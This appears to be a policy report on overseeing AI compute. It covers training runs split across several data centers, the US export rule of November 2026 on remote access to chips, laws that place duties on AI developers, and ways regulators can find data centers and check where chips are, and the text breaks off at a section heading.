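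OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to perform more than 50 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days by the same formula. It could devote most of that to thousands of experiments, each far below any threshold. Labs find better training methods through such experiments, so a regulator that saw only the final run would learn about an advance late. Labs also use finished models to automate their own research, which counts as inference.

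A threshold on each company's total compute would cover this work and affect few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used between 20% and 30% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Cloud providers could also apply such a threshold more easily, because they would need only their billing records. A regulator could use it to identify which companies could be doing dangerous work on a large scale, but would have to ask the lab what the work was.

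### Training across several sites

The counts so far assume that one operator hosts the whole run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines what happens when that assumption fails. It uses "distributed" for training that one company coordinates across distant data centers, and "decentralised" for training on computers that many volunteers contribute, with nobody in charge.

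The usual method for both is to give each site a full copy of the model and its own part of the data. The sites train separately and combine their results at intervals. The chips are idle while the results are combined, which takes longer over a slow connection. In one of Kryś and colleagues' examples, the chips calculate for 4 seconds and then wait 60 seconds, so they work only 6% of the time. That would lower utilization in the chip-count formula from 40% to 2.5%, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 520,000 H100s instead of 32,500.

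Newer methods combine the copies far less often. In the same example, combining them once every 500 steps brings the working time back to 97%. Early studies found that models trained this way were about as good as models trained the ordinary way, and one found that the methods worked better as models grew. Whether these methods match ordinary training at the frontier is less certain.

AI companies want to split training runs across several data centers mostly because of the electricity they need. The largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which is very hard to supply in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has said how far apart the data centers were.

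#### What happens to the records

When all the sites belong to one operator, as Google's do, its records still cover the whole run. An inspection or a power meter at one site would cover only part of the run, and the sites may be in different countries.

The records are much weaker evidence when the sites belong to different operators, because each operator bills only for its own part. A provider also can't tell from its own records whether a medium-sized job stands alone or is part of a larger one. A customer can use several operators without intending to hide anything. OpenAI, for example, rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

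A developer could also split a run deliberately to stay below a threshold. Kryś and colleagues conclude that the newer methods make this much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. They think such splitting would be hard to detect unless cloud providers share information. They also think work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. They cite a more optimistic paper by Seferis and Fist, which argues that detection is probably feasible.

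Heim and colleagues relied mainly on a threshold near the frontier to guard against splitting a training run, because each part would still be too large to go unnoticed. A fixed threshold gradually loses this advantage as the frontier advances, because the parts of a run that is just above the threshold look more and more like ordinary commercial rentals, and more operators can host them.

If every provider reported its large customers to one authority, along with chip-hours, chip type and dates, the authority could add up each customer's use across all providers. The providers would have to identify customers consistently, including the people who control them, or one developer renting through three companies would look like three small customers. Reporting to an authority instead of to each other could also ease the antitrust problem, because providers wouldn't see their competitors' customer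 lists.

A pooled total would not show what the customer had trained, but it would give the authority a reason to ask, which no single provider would have had. It would also leave out operators in countries that didn't take part, and chips that labs run themselves, unless the labs had to report too.

#### Training with no operator in charge

Pooled cloud records would help little in monitoring decentralised training, because much of the hardware could belong to private individuals. Kryś and colleagues point out that a fully decentralised network would have no obvious point at which it could be shut down, though no project was fully decentralised when they wrote.

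Decentralised training projects were still small. The start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of around 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, using chips on different continents. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. The decentralised models also did worse on tests than ordinary models of similar size, although the projects mainly aimed to show that such training was possible. By mid-2025, the leading start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million, roughly the cost of renting H100s for one run of 10^26 FLOP.

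Volunteers can supply a lot of hardware to a project they care about. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first network to pass 10^18 operations per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would require sustaining about 13 times that rate, and AI training is much harder to divide among home computers than protein simulation.

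Reinforcement learning may be easier to divide among contributors, because most of the computation goes into generating answers. Contributors can do that separately and send back only the answers and their scores. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect decentralised projects to be better at improving existing models than at training large ones from scratch. This is more of a concern for a regulator worried about how people use open-weight models than for one monitoring frontier training.

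Kryś and colleagues still expect hyperscalers to lead in developing the most advanced AI. Spreading a training run across many sites doesn't reduce the compute it needs, and the largest companies can adopt any method that works well for volunteers. They can also afford the best chips, in which ultra-fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost.

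## Which laws reach which operators

A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers almost any foreign data center that uses advanced AI chips, whether a hyperscaler, a neocloud or a state runs it. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting those chips. It doesn't require anyone to report large training runs, and it doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. Laws in the European Union, California and New York do cover the largest models, but nearly all the duties they impose fall on AI developers rather than on the operators of the chips.

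### The American reporting rules that lapsed

The United States came closest to the researchers' proposals in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers report their plans for training any model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power.

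That is about 100,000 H100 chips in one data center, counting their 16-bit speed, or roughly the size of xAI's first cluster in Memphis. The hardware requirement applied regardless of who owned the chips or what they were for, so it would have covered the largest lab-built data centers on the same terms as those of cloud companies.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its owners, and to certify each year that they had a program for doing so. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule exempted American customers. Its identity checks had no size threshold, which explains much of the privacy criticism.

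President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reports on large runs and clusters. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the department could have gone ahead with them, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

California's legislature also passed a bill in August 2024, SB 1047, that would have placed duties on anyone running a cluster of about the size specified in Biden's order. Before renting out enough compute to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to identify the customer and ask what the compute was for. It would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the frontier AI law he signed a year later places no such duties on operators.

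### The threshold in the November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. In 2009 and 2014, it took the position that selling computing capacity was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

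BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The most important part for cloud companies is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. Subsidiaries elsewhere count if their ultimate parent is based in one of these countries.

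Law firms differ slightly on how many countries that is. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 besides Macau, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22. The difference hardly matters for AI, because China is by far the most important of them.

A large amount means more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in American export rules. For one chip,

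TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 15,832. The result is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, where the chip is twice as fast but each operation has half as many bits. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so the number of H100s at the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

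The number is lower for newer chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or four of its GB300 server racks, would exceed the threshold.

This threshold is far lower than those in the know-your-customer proposals, which were meant to catch only frontier developers. In 90 days, 758 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization, less than a fortieth of 10^26. They would cost about $13 million a year to rent at 2025 prices, and their servers would draw little more than 1 megawatt. BIS guidance from May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

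TPP measures capacity, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A customer with 750 H100s would stay below it indefinitely but could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months.

It is also unclear whether an operator has to add together the compute it provides to all its restricted customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as counting all the access that restricted companies receive at a data center, whereas Katten advises operators to track compute for each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s at the same site, the data center would be over the threshold on WilmerHale's reading but well below it on Katten's approach.

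An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several of its own sites. The rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even if the links are purely digital. But a Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies, and each company might reasonably believe it was below the threshold. If the ten sites could train together efficiently, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under six weeks. Lawyers might argue that this makes them linked data centers, but the suppliers probably wouldn't know that their sites were being used together. With a threshold this low, the rule has no equivalent of Heim and colleagues' safeguard against splitting a run.

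### Questions passed along the supply chain

A Taiwanese company that wants to sell servers with Nvidia chips to a data center in Norway must first find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. It must keep this information and be able to give it to BIS. If the data center can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt, get a license or give up the sale.

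If the sale goes ahead without a license, the seller must give the data center a written notice. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must explain that providing compute above the threshold to restricted companies requires a license, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for this purpose must obtain it. The Norwegian operator may therefore need a US license if it later replaces a German customer with a Chinese company's subsidiary, even though the chips haven't moved.

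The operator also has to consider its customers' customers. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 2,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a client in Beijing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this can count as providing compute for the Chinese company, even though the start-up is neither Chinese nor Chinese-owned. An ordinary identity check would miss this, and the operator may have no good way of finding out about the client, because its records cover the start-up's identity and use of the chips but not the start-up's contracts.

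Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need. Katten suggests that new contracts should ban use or resale for restricted companies, require customers to describe their work, and let the operator audit, suspend or terminate the service. Such clauses would also help with AI oversight more generally if they covered more than ties to restricted countries. An operator could use its audit right to act as a verifier and its suspension right to act as an enforcer, two of the roles that Heim and colleagues proposed.

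Ownership is the hardest part of these checks. A Chinese company could move its headquarters to Singapore, or spin off a subsidiary there, and still be run by the same people in Beijing. According to National Law Review, BIS wants customer checks to cover control as well as ownership so that companies can't avoid the rule by restructuring. A small GPU cloud would need to investigate shareholders and voting rights in several countries.

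### Existing customers and recommendation systems

A data center that was already providing a significant amount of compute to restricted companies must get a license by about 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to continue doing so. Applying by then is not enough. BIS reviews applications case by case, and a data center without a license may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

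The rule's wording is very open to dispute. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS does not define a "significant volume" of compute for existing services, but suggests that the 12 million threshold is a reasonable guide. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift. The threat of losing future chips may be enough to make a growing neocloud comply, since it constantly needs more of them, but an operator that already has all the chips it wants has less reason to worry.

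The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or content to show users. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips abroad to rank videos, provided it uses them for nothing else and the supplier reports the arrangement. The report must name the customer, state the amount of compute and describe the checks the supplier made. The exception does not cover systems that generate text, images or software. Katten notes that the rule's introduction appears to contradict the exception by giving operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a license.

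Operators would have difficulty checking that a customer uses the chips only for recommendations. Recommender systems need training too, so detecting a training job wouldn't be enough to identify the kind of model. Rahman and Tajdari didn't design their classifier to tell a recommender from a language model. On a bare-metal rental, the operator would probably have to rely largely on the customer's word.

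### Control through the chips

In 2023, Egan and Heim expected regulation to cover five American cloud companies. WilmerHale explains that the November rule, which has no list of cloud companies, applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. It applies in the same way to a Norwegian phone company with 1,000 H100s, Nebius, Humain and Microsoft's data center in Dublin. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers.

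Chip supply is a better control point than the cloud market for dealing with the growing number of operators, because regulators do not have to license each one. Nvidia made most of the world's AI compute, so BIS can require Nvidia and the server companies it supplies to question their customers. A new neocloud will then have to answer before it gets its first chips.

Control through suppliers also has weaknesses. A supplier deals with the operator mainly when it sells chips, but the operator's customers may change every month. A supplier also loses a sale if it asks questions and gets a bad answer, though the presumption against suppliers gives them a strong reason to ask. Smugglers and dealers in used servers may not ask at all.

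The November rule also abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS had never enforced, and with it a program that would have given the government more direct access to data centers. BIS introduced the program in 2024 to let foreign data centers get advance approval to receive chips without individual licenses. In return, they had to accept conditions, which could include on-site inspections by American officials and limits on whom they served, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a later version with regular reporting to BIS. That version also tried to distinguish who owned the building, who owned the chips and who could use the compute. The new controls cover many more operators but give officials much less information about each one.

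### Doubts about chips already installed

BIS has clear authority over the shipment of chips, but its authority over what a foreign company does with them years later is much less certain. WilmerHale doubts that the export control law covers every part of the rule, because BIS had long said that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power to control remote access to chips, so it will have some trouble arguing that it already had that power.

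The bill has support from both parties, but it had not become law by 18 November 2026. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The most contentious part of the rule concerns past sales. Since 2023, American regulations have required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS now says this requirement always covered exports to a data center outside China if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of its compute. It encourages companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. In June 2026, by contrast, BIS had told legitimate data center operators that its guidance on Chinese-headquartered companies did not require them to stop using their chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to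 D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

An operator in Malaysia that signed a large Chinese customer in 2024 may need a license to keep serving it, and BIS may regard the operator's original purchase of its chips as illegal. Katten advises companies to talk to a lawyer before reporting themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects contestable. If a court rejected them, the duty to question customers before a new sale would probably survive because it is tied to a shipment, but the control over chips already installed would be more vulnerable.

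BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. BIS's commitment to it will matter a good deal, since BIS will handle the licenses and decide which violations to pursue.

### How little the rule covers as AI oversight

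The November rule controls who gets compute, regardless of how they use it. If a Japanese company rented 100,000 chips in Norway to train the world's most capable model, it would need no license and nobody would have to report the run. If a Chinese bank rented 800 H100s at the same site to detect fraud, the supplier would need a license. This makes sense for a rule about competition with China, but the rule would not cover most of the dangerous training runs by developers without ties to a restricted country.

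The rule also does not cover data centers in the United States. National Law Review explains that a chip installed there has not been exported, so the rule as written does not stop a Chinese company from renting a cluster in Texas. The new control on remote access matters most for compute outside the United States and China, which Epoch estimates is about 18% of the total.

Leaving out American data centers makes some sense, because the United States could use other laws there to get information or stop a customer. Egan and Heim preferred that Chinese customers rent from American providers, but their argument depended on someone monitoring those customers, and no general American rule appears to require that.

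BIS also receives little information automatically. The data center tells its supplier about its customer checks, and the supplier keeps the information in case BIS asks for it, much as Heim and colleagues suggested for usage records. The information covers who the customers and their owners are but not what they trained, and each supplier holds only the part it received.

Under the rule, BIS relies much more on pressuring other governments than on cooperating with them. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions and new license requirements for chips. Pressure may stop some sales faster than the common standard that Heim and colleagues hoped for, but it gives a foreign regulator little reason to share what it learns about a training run unrelated to China.

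### The exclusion for American companies in five countries

Under a separate part of the rule, suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no restricted company will use them, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there too high. This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Applicants in the United Arab Emirates that still need a license can expect approval, according to A&O Shearman.

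The exclusion favors American companies over foreign ones, whatever their size. CoreWeave has contracted power in Indonesia and qualifies just as Microsoft does. The Dutch company Nebius and the British company Nscale would need licenses for the same chips, as would a local phone company. If an American neocloud and a foreign one bid for the same customer in Jakarta, the American one could promise a delivery date while the other waited for BIS to decide on its license.

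The hyperscalers will probably still gain most. They buy the most chips and already have clouds in Singapore and Brazil, so they can take customers from local companies that are waiting for licenses. A small American neocloud would have to build a business there first. The paperwork isn't much of an obstacle for either, because the exclusion requires whoever supplies the chips to do the reporting.

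The supplier must report its chip deliveries each month, including the parties, the destination and the chips' total processing performance (TPP). For chips going to anyone else, BIS gets similar information from the license application. BIS should therefore have a fairly complete record of legal deliveries to these five countries, the closest thing in the rule to a register of AI clusters. The record won't show who rents the chips or whether they have been moved since delivery.

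The exclusion could also make American oversight easier by shifting compute to operators that the United States can regulate because of their nationality. But it gives the five governments a reason to look for chips from other countries, especially if they want data centers under national control. American companies may also lose their advantage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centers abroad, though it is unclear whether this will become policy.

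An American company in Malaysia still has to follow the rule on restricted customers. WilmerHale notes that the rule, section 744.24, has no exception for data centers that American companies run. Google could install a cluster in Malaysia without a license and still need one to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company.

### Laws addressed to developers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developer of a general-purpose AI model, which it calls the "provider", rather than on the cloud company. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and document how much compute the training took. These duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, even if it trained the model outside the EU.

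California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois lawmakers have also focused on developers.

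A law that applies to developers works well for a lab that runs its own chips, because the lab must comply wherever it trains. The regulator also has to deal with only perhaps a few dozen developers, and can ask them directly about data, tests and the finished model's abilities.

Relying on developers to come forward weakens these laws. Suppose an unknown start-up rents 35,000 H100s from a neocloud in Texas and trains a model above 10^26 operations. California's law would apply if the start-up did business in California. But if the start-up kept quiet, that law would not require the neocloud to tell anyone about the rental. An employee might report the start-up, or somebody might notice when it released the model. A model used only internally could remain unknown.

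Tax authorities handle a similar problem by having employers report wages separately from their workers, so a worker who leaves out income knows the authority can compare the two reports. Cloud companies could report large customers in the same way, which would make developers' own reports much more trustworthy. Neither kind of law currently requires this. The November rule collects information about some customers but not about training, and the European and state laws collect information about models but don't require an independent record of the compute.

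Laws for developers affect operators indirectly. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, so a developer that rents chips has to get security commitments from its cloud company. Lambda might improve its security because Anthropic needs it to, even though Lambda has no obligation to the Commission. But a customer planning to misuse a model would be unlikely to insist on these commitments.

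### Duties in force, by kind of operator

The table below summarizes how the American, European and state rules discussed here stood in December 2026. It leaves out checks that companies make for commercial reasons. "Restricted" customers are those tied to China or the other countries in the November rule, and the threshold is 12 million TPP.

| Operator | Identity checks | Usage records | Reporting of large runs | Power to refuse service |
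|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler or neocloud in the United States | Screening against sanctions lists | No duty specific to AI | None | Under its contract |
| American cloud company abroad | Ownership and control, to satisfy chip suppliers | Needs to know how much compute restricted customers can use | None | Must refuse restricted customers above the threshold unless licensed |
| Foreign neocloud with American chips | The same | The same | None | The same |
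| State-backed cluster abroad with American chips | The same, plus any host-country rules | The same, plus any conditions on its chip licenses | None under the November rule | The same, though the host government may give conflicting orders |
| Reseller abroad that runs no chips | Depends on what the operator demands by contract | Depends on the contract | None | Under its contract |
| Lab using its own chips | No outside customers to check | Must document training compute for the largest models it sells in the EU | Must notify the Commission of those models | No outside company can refuse |

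## Finding and supervising a growing number of operators

A regulator can do little about a data center it doesn't know exists. It has to find the sites, learn who runs the chips in them, collect and check records, and act on the results. The largest sites are easy to find, and outsiders can already estimate their size fairly well. Small sites are much harder to find, and newer chips have made a small site powerful enough for a large training run.

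### Following the chips from the factory

Chip makers are the easiest place to start because there are so few of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. A regulator with legal powers could also demand Nvidia's invoices rather than estimate sales from revenue as Epoch AI does.

However, an invoice shows only the first buyer. Epoch AI notes that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer".

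A chip registry would extend the record beyond the first sale. Each chip would have a unique number, and its owner would report every transfer until the chip was destroyed, much as car owners do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says this is possible in the near term and that analysts can already use customs data to spot countries that smugglers route chips through. But a smuggled chip would stay in the registry under its last registered owner's name until an inspector counted that owner's chips.

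Under the November 2026 export rule, chip factories and assembly companies now need a license to hand over certain advanced chips unless the company that designed them is approved or authorized, according to Holland & Knight. This makes it harder for an unknown designer to supply a data center without the US government noticing.

Employees may know about diverted chips before any regulator does. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS, the US export control agency, would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill could bring BIS much better information but also add considerably to its work.

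### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers without legal powers find large AI data centers. They start with news, company announcements and existing databases, then search satellite images for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of how much computing happens inside:

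IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses, and the overhead accounts for heat from other sources. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

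Most estimates are less accurate than that. Epoch AI expects 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. Epoch first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which it rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

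Analysts can check the images against permits. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators, their capacity and the owner's name. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but the largest new sites increasingly have too little backup to run everything. Applications can also show plans before construction starts, though plans change and many countries publish few such documents.

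The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that satellite images are a useful independent check because permits and company statements aren't reliable enough on their own. The study builds on Epoch AI's project, so it doesn't independently test Epoch's accuracy.

Epoch AI's survey of frontier data centers began with 13 American sites holding about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 6 November 2026 it covered an estimated 45%, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. Even at the top of that range, more than a fifth of the world's AI compute is at sites the survey doesn't include.

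Epoch AI says that many data centers below 100 megawatts may be missing from its data, and some could host very large training runs. Servers using the chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems would draw about 27 megawatts to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Epoch's usual allowances for other equipment and cooling bring the total for the site to about 43 megawatts. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period would need only about 4 megawatts.

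Some larger buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Infrared images can reveal a hidden data center by its heat, but they can't distinguish AI from other computing.

### Learning who runs a site

A satellite image doesn't show who operates the chips, and a permit may name only the landlord. Even after thorough analysis, Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a data center or how much of it they use, because the contracts are secret.

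The simplest solution is to make operators register. Each would list its sites, the number and type of chips at each, and the companies above and below it in the supply chain. The regulator could then compare the register with chip sales and with sites found in satellite images. If Nvidia's records showed 5,000 chips going to a company that had registered 1,000, the regulator would know to question that company.

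Comparing two lists can also give an estimate of how many sites are missing from both. If one list has *a* sites, the other has *b*, and *m* are on both, then

total number of sites ≈ a × b ÷ m

Suppose satellites find 60 sites, operators register 80, and 48 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100, and the two lists together contain 92 different sites, so about eight are missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. In practice, large sites are likely to be on both lists and hidden ones on neither, so more than eight are probably missing.

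### Checking where a chip is

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server in a known place. The chip answers with a secret key that identifies it, and since nothing travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometers of that server, so it can't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is about 2,000 kilometers away. An owner who delays the answer can only make the chip look farther away than it is. The check assumes that nobody has copied the chip's secret key to another device.

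*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that using software to verify where chips are located would require several dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could support this. It would be much cheaper than sending inspectors to every site, but it would show only that a chip is in Malaysia, for example, and not whether a developer in Beijing is using it.

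Nvidia has begun requiring checks of this kind. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that certain overseas cloud companies would have to verify where their chips were. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, neoclouds based outside the United States must install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool and let it confirm chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a tiny part of a world stock that was already about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

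Nvidia also plans to inspect some deliveries in person. It hasn't said what would happen to a customer that refused, but Huang told the Senate committee that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major customer, after somebody blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China.

#### The Chip Security Act

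Congress may make some form of chip verification compulsory. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version does not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, though press reports often describe the act as a chip-tracking bill. It accepts existing security practices in some cases and lets the Commerce Department waive some rules that would hurt American competitiveness.

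The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the department a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. One mechanism would be enough, such as location signals or periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, so a company could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrived. This is a good objection, and short-notice visits would answer it without new technology.

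The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, though its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable.

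The bill had not become law by early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were trying to include it in the annual defense bill, and that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions of some kind. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the proposed chip measures would pass (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

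### Which hardware tools are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI chips. The table below groups the most relevant ones by rating.

| Readiness | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | Billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections, closing accounts | Records cover one company at a time, and inspections take many people |
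| Near term | Industry-wide identity checks, chip registries, location checks by signal delay | They show who has a chip or where it is, but not how they use it |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant metering inside the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, hardware off-switches | No working version is secure enough |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several parties approve them cryptographically | Nobody has built a prototype |

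The tools that depend least on an operator's honesty are mostly the least developed. On-chip metering is one example. The H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are for debugging and an owner could tamper with them. A tamper-resistant meter would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Even if work had started in early 2026, the meter would not be in general use until sometime between 2031 and 2034.

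Some proposed chip designs would enforce rules as well as measure use. In one, the chip must regularly renew a license from a regulator, and it slows to 1% of its normal speed if the license expires. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports Nvidia's objection that hackers could exploit any such feature. Foreign governments would also be reluctant to buy chips that the US government could switch off, especially for a cluster they built to depend less on the United States.

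The readiness ratings come from one researcher's reading of the literature, and a few are probably out of date. According to the paper, confidential computing on AI chips does not support several chips at once, but Asad and Grunseid have since tested it on eight. Tools of this kind could therefore arrive sooner than the ratings suggest, though a frontier cluster uses far more than eight chips.

### The people available to do it

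People will have to do most of the checking for the next few years, and the agencies that employ them are small. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2024 and between 500 and 600 employees, who also oversee exports of many other goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises developers of the largest models, had more than 125 employees in 2025. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year. It has many technical experts, but it tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to inspect a data center. These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and some of the budgets may have grown since.

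BIS had trouble keeping up before the November rule added to its work. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of export license applications were waiting, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Many applications under the rule will probably arrive together, because existing data centers face the same February 2027 deadline.

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly an investigation can move. According to New York Times reporting summarized by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents spent months looking into the company before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, until 23 November 2026, three and a half weeks after the case became a national scandal. The transfer followed a call or message from Nvidia's lawyers, so the delay may have had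 more to do with politics than a lack of staff. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

### What small clouds can afford

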